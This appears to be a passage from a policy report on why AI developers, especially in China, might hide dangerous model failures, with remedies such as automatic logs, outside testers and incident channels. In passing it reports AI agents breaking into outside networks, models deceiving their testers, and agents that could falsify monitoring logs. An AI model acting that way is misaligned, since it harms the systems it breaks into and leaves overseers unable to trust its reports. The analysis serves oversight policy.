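Hiding a dangerous tendency in an AI model does less harm at first than hiding an outbreak. If cases double every six days, a 24-day delay multiplies them by 16. A model's dangerous tendency does not grow this way before the company releases the model or starts using it for real work. That leaves more time to correct a cover-up, but also less pressure to do so.

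Drexel and Kelley's example closest to a laboratory failure is the case of He Jiankui, a scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had secretly created the first gene-edited babies. He expected praise and at first received some, but the government turned against him after an international outcry, and he went to prison. The world probably learned of the experiment because he wanted credit for it. Engineers whose model has deceived its testers can hope for credit only if they present the result as research, as ROME's developers did.

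There are few AI developers, and the regulator knows them. SemiAnalysis counted nine leading Chinese developers, whereas SARS could turn up in any hospital. An inspector who visited each developer once a month would make 108 visits a year, and a result hidden on a random day would face an inspection about two weeks later on average. The Party's inspection teams take about two and a half years to reach a problem hidden in a province. This difference makes hidden AI results much more likely to surface, provided that Beijing sends inspectors who know what to look for.

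Company managers also have no scorecard. They don't lose promotions over missed growth targets or street protests, so one of the main reasons mayors keep quiet doesn't apply to them. They do face pressure from launch dates, investors and a regulator whose reactions they can't predict. Local officials who are counting on an AI company to meet their growth targets are in much the same position as mayors. J. Prefecture's propaganda department shielded counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders, and a favored AI company may get similar protection from the provincial office that receives its reports.

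When a developer publishes a model's weights, foreigners can test the model, and no provincial leader can stop them from publishing what they find. Hong Kong's newspapers played a similar role in the 2003 SARS outbreak. China's new export controls on AI may not end this outside testing, since Concordia AI concluded in October 2026 that they did not mean the end of open weights. But outside tests can't show what the developer's own agents did during training, and they come too late to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

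National prestige discourages disclosure, especially once the news reaches Beijing. The United States is restricting China's access to computing power, and on November 16, 2026, its Commerce Department limited remote use of certain advanced chips. Drexel told Webster that chip restrictions were worthwhile because they kept dangerous capabilities out of Chinese hands. A Chinese company that admits its model is dangerous therefore gives Washington a reason to tighten the restrictions. The controls may slow the development of risky models, as Drexel hopes, but they also discourage companies from admitting that they have one.

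China's top leaders have at least said that they care about AI safety. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in a Party newspaper, describes Xi telling Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. An official who hides an AI failure now risks defying Xi's stated wishes. That ought to discourage concealment, but officials in Wuhan hid cases in 2019 even though epidemics were a stated priority then.

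### Which failures would stay hidden?

In the model of reporting, people conceal a failure when their loss from reporting it, r, exceeds the penalty for concealment, P, times the chance that it comes out, q. The numbers below are guesses based on the rules and cases described so far. For example, P is low for a test result that has harmed nobody, because the legal penalty is usually a warning.

| Failure | r | P | q | Average loss from hiding it (qP) | Likely choice |
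|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming result in an internal test | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Hide |
| Agent enters an outside network and does little damage | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | Hide |
| Agent does obvious damage to an outside network | 4 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | Report |
| Flaw in released weights | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | Report |

Concealment is by far most likely for the internal test. The company would hide the result even if the chance of discovery rose to 60%. This conclusion depends mostly on the low penalty and the low chance of discovery, which both seem realistic for a private company that doesn't publish its weights. A company that plans to publish them has to expect that somebody will find the same fault within months, so its choice moves toward the bottom row.

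The choice between reporting and hiding is closer for a quiet intrusion. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so a victim's own defenses may not raise q very much. The company would report such an intrusion if it thought discovery was more than 40% likely.

These predictions would be much the same for an American company. The main differences are in q, because American reporters, researchers and former employees can publish what they learn, and in what happens to the report after it leaves the company.

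### Logs that nobody has to send

Automatic monitors have worked better than any other remedy, since they exposed how far cities had been understating their pollution. A computing cluster could similarly send the regulator an automatic record whenever an AI agent connects to a forbidden address or gains new permissions. Such records can catch problems that developers have missed, as a cloud provider's firewall did with ROME. They would work as the pollution monitors did only if they were sent without waiting for a manager's approval, since that wait disabled the disease reporting system in Wuhan.

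Logs would be most useful for detecting quiet intrusions. They would show little about a model that gives its testers false answers, because its network traffic would look normal. A capable agent might also falsify any log it can reach.

The drawback is that the state would receive a large flow of sensitive data. Chinese intelligence agencies can already draw on companies' reports of software flaws, and a foreign customer would not want them to have records of its AI agents as well. Someone also has to read the logs, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in among billions of runs. A feed limited to a few kinds of event would expose less and be easier to read, but it would miss anything its designers had not thought of.

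### Forgiveness for early reports

Lighter penalties for prompt reporting lower r. If a company lost 2 instead of 4 by promptly reporting a quiet intrusion, it would report, because it would lose 3 on average by hiding the intrusion. For an alarming test result, the same reduction would lower r from 2 to 1, still well above 0.3, so the company would stay silent. China's leniency rules for cybersecurity incidents could therefore encourage companies to report agents that have broken into a network, but might do little to encourage them to report warnings that come before any harm.

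As in Levitt and Snyder's model, leniency reduces the penalty for carelessness, so a developer that expects forgiveness may test less carefully before a launch. The Chinese rules guard against this by offering leniency only to companies that took good precautions. The government also has to keep its promises of leniency, and an executive who remembers DiDi may doubt that a provincial office's promise will bind the national regulator.

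### Testers from outside

Officials in Qing China hid fewer disasters when the emperor's censors were present, and outside testers of AI models could have a similar effect. If testers independently found half of all alarming faults, the chance that a hidden test result came out would rise from 10% to 55%. The company would then lose 1.65 on average by hiding the result, still less than the 2 it would lose by reporting it. If leniency also cut the loss from reporting to 1, the company would report. With these numbers, neither outside testing nor leniency would be enough alone.

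Testing takes scarce computing time and delays launches, and companies must trust the testers with their secrets. Testers may go easy on a company if they depend on it for access, and a government body may do the same if it has already certified the company's model. The tests can also be dangerous, since several of the 2026 break-ins began during testing.

In China the cheapest improvement would be for CAICT, the academy under MIIT, to choose the models it tests.

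### Engineers who speak up

Kelley told Webster that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections" and rarely reach the public, so they face a severe backlash for little effect. This overstates the lack of legal protection, since the Cybersecurity Law promises to keep informants' identities secret, but it fairly describes what happened to Li Wenliang. Jiang Yanyong did have an effect, but he was retired and affiliated with a well-known hospital.

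A protected channel would let engineers report safety failures to someone other than their manager. Keeping an informant's name secret does little when only four people saw the result, so the rules would also have to punish employers who dismiss or demote informants, and compensate informants who lose their jobs anyway. The CAC could reward tips about alarming model behavior, as the health authorities now do for outbreaks.

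Some tips would be false or malicious, just as Qing officials in Gansu invented droughts to steal relief money. Managers who fear informants may also let fewer people see test results, so fewer engineers could recognize a danger. Tips would have to go straight to Beijing, because provincial CAC officials may want to protect the company.

### Warning other countries

After SARS, the WHO's member states rewrote the International Health Regulations. Since the new version took effect in 2007, governments have had to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. Officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread across borders, and must notify the WHO if the answer to any two is yes. The WHO can also use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, but it has no power to punish a government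 that fails to report.

The WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a notice on the city health commission's website. Drexel and Kelley charge that the Chinese government lied to the WHO, which then misadvised the world. The internal memo of January 14, 2020 is good evidence for a slightly narrower claim, that health officials in Beijing privately feared human-to-human spread for six days before the public heard of it. The duty to notify did not prevent this delay, though the rules let the WHO start asking questions without waiting for Beijing.

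AI has no such treaty. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks on AI's risks and benefits in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which say much the same, except that the White House replaced "AI" with "SI" for "super intelligence".

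Progress since then has been slow. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. At the Shenzhen summit, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

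Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentioned this. The next round of talks was due on November 27, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. By early December, there was no public confirmation that it had taken place or sign of what it had achieved.

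A bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing is much weaker than the duty to notify the WHO. It has no published definition of an incident, no deadline and no third party that can ask questions. It also leaves out every other country, though the organizations that American AI agents disturbed in 2026 included an Australian government agency and a German wiki.

Each government can use the channel to share only what it knows. If a company in Zhejiang keeps a test result secret, Beijing can't pass it on. Washington wouldn't know about an American company's secret result either, since no US law required the disclosures of 2026. Beijing would also hesitate to tell a rival that restricts its access to chips about a dangerous Chinese model, though a confidential warning is easier to give than a public one.

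The channel may be more useful for asking about incidents than for admitting to them. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible. If a Chinese agent broke into an American company, American officials could send Beijing the technical traces and ask which developer's machines they came from. Beijing would then learn, from outside its own hierarchy, of a failure that the developer and its province might have hidden. A Chinese company that expected such an inquiry would have more reason to report first.

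Neither government could easily check the other's answers. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that inspectors can count missiles but would find it much harder to establish an algorithm's capabilities from outside. Drexel suggested in his interview that the United States should monitor Chinese AI laboratories itself, drawing on its experience with Chinese biological, nuclear and space programs. That might reveal some failures, but it would also look like espionage, and China already keeps some AI staff from traveling because of what they know. Rules for developers would be easier to compare than information that each side keeps secret, and Gilad Abiri, in a commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

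Political disputes could also close the channel. China's Commerce Ministry placed the first AI dialogue inside the two countries' trade consultations, which gives it senior attention but ties it to disputes over tariffs and chips, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the two militaries' talks on preventing accidents at sea, held under a 1998 agreement, stopped in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and resumed only in April 2024. A newer memorandum on military accidents, which Beijing announced after the September summit, was still unfinished in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The current trade truce runs out in January.
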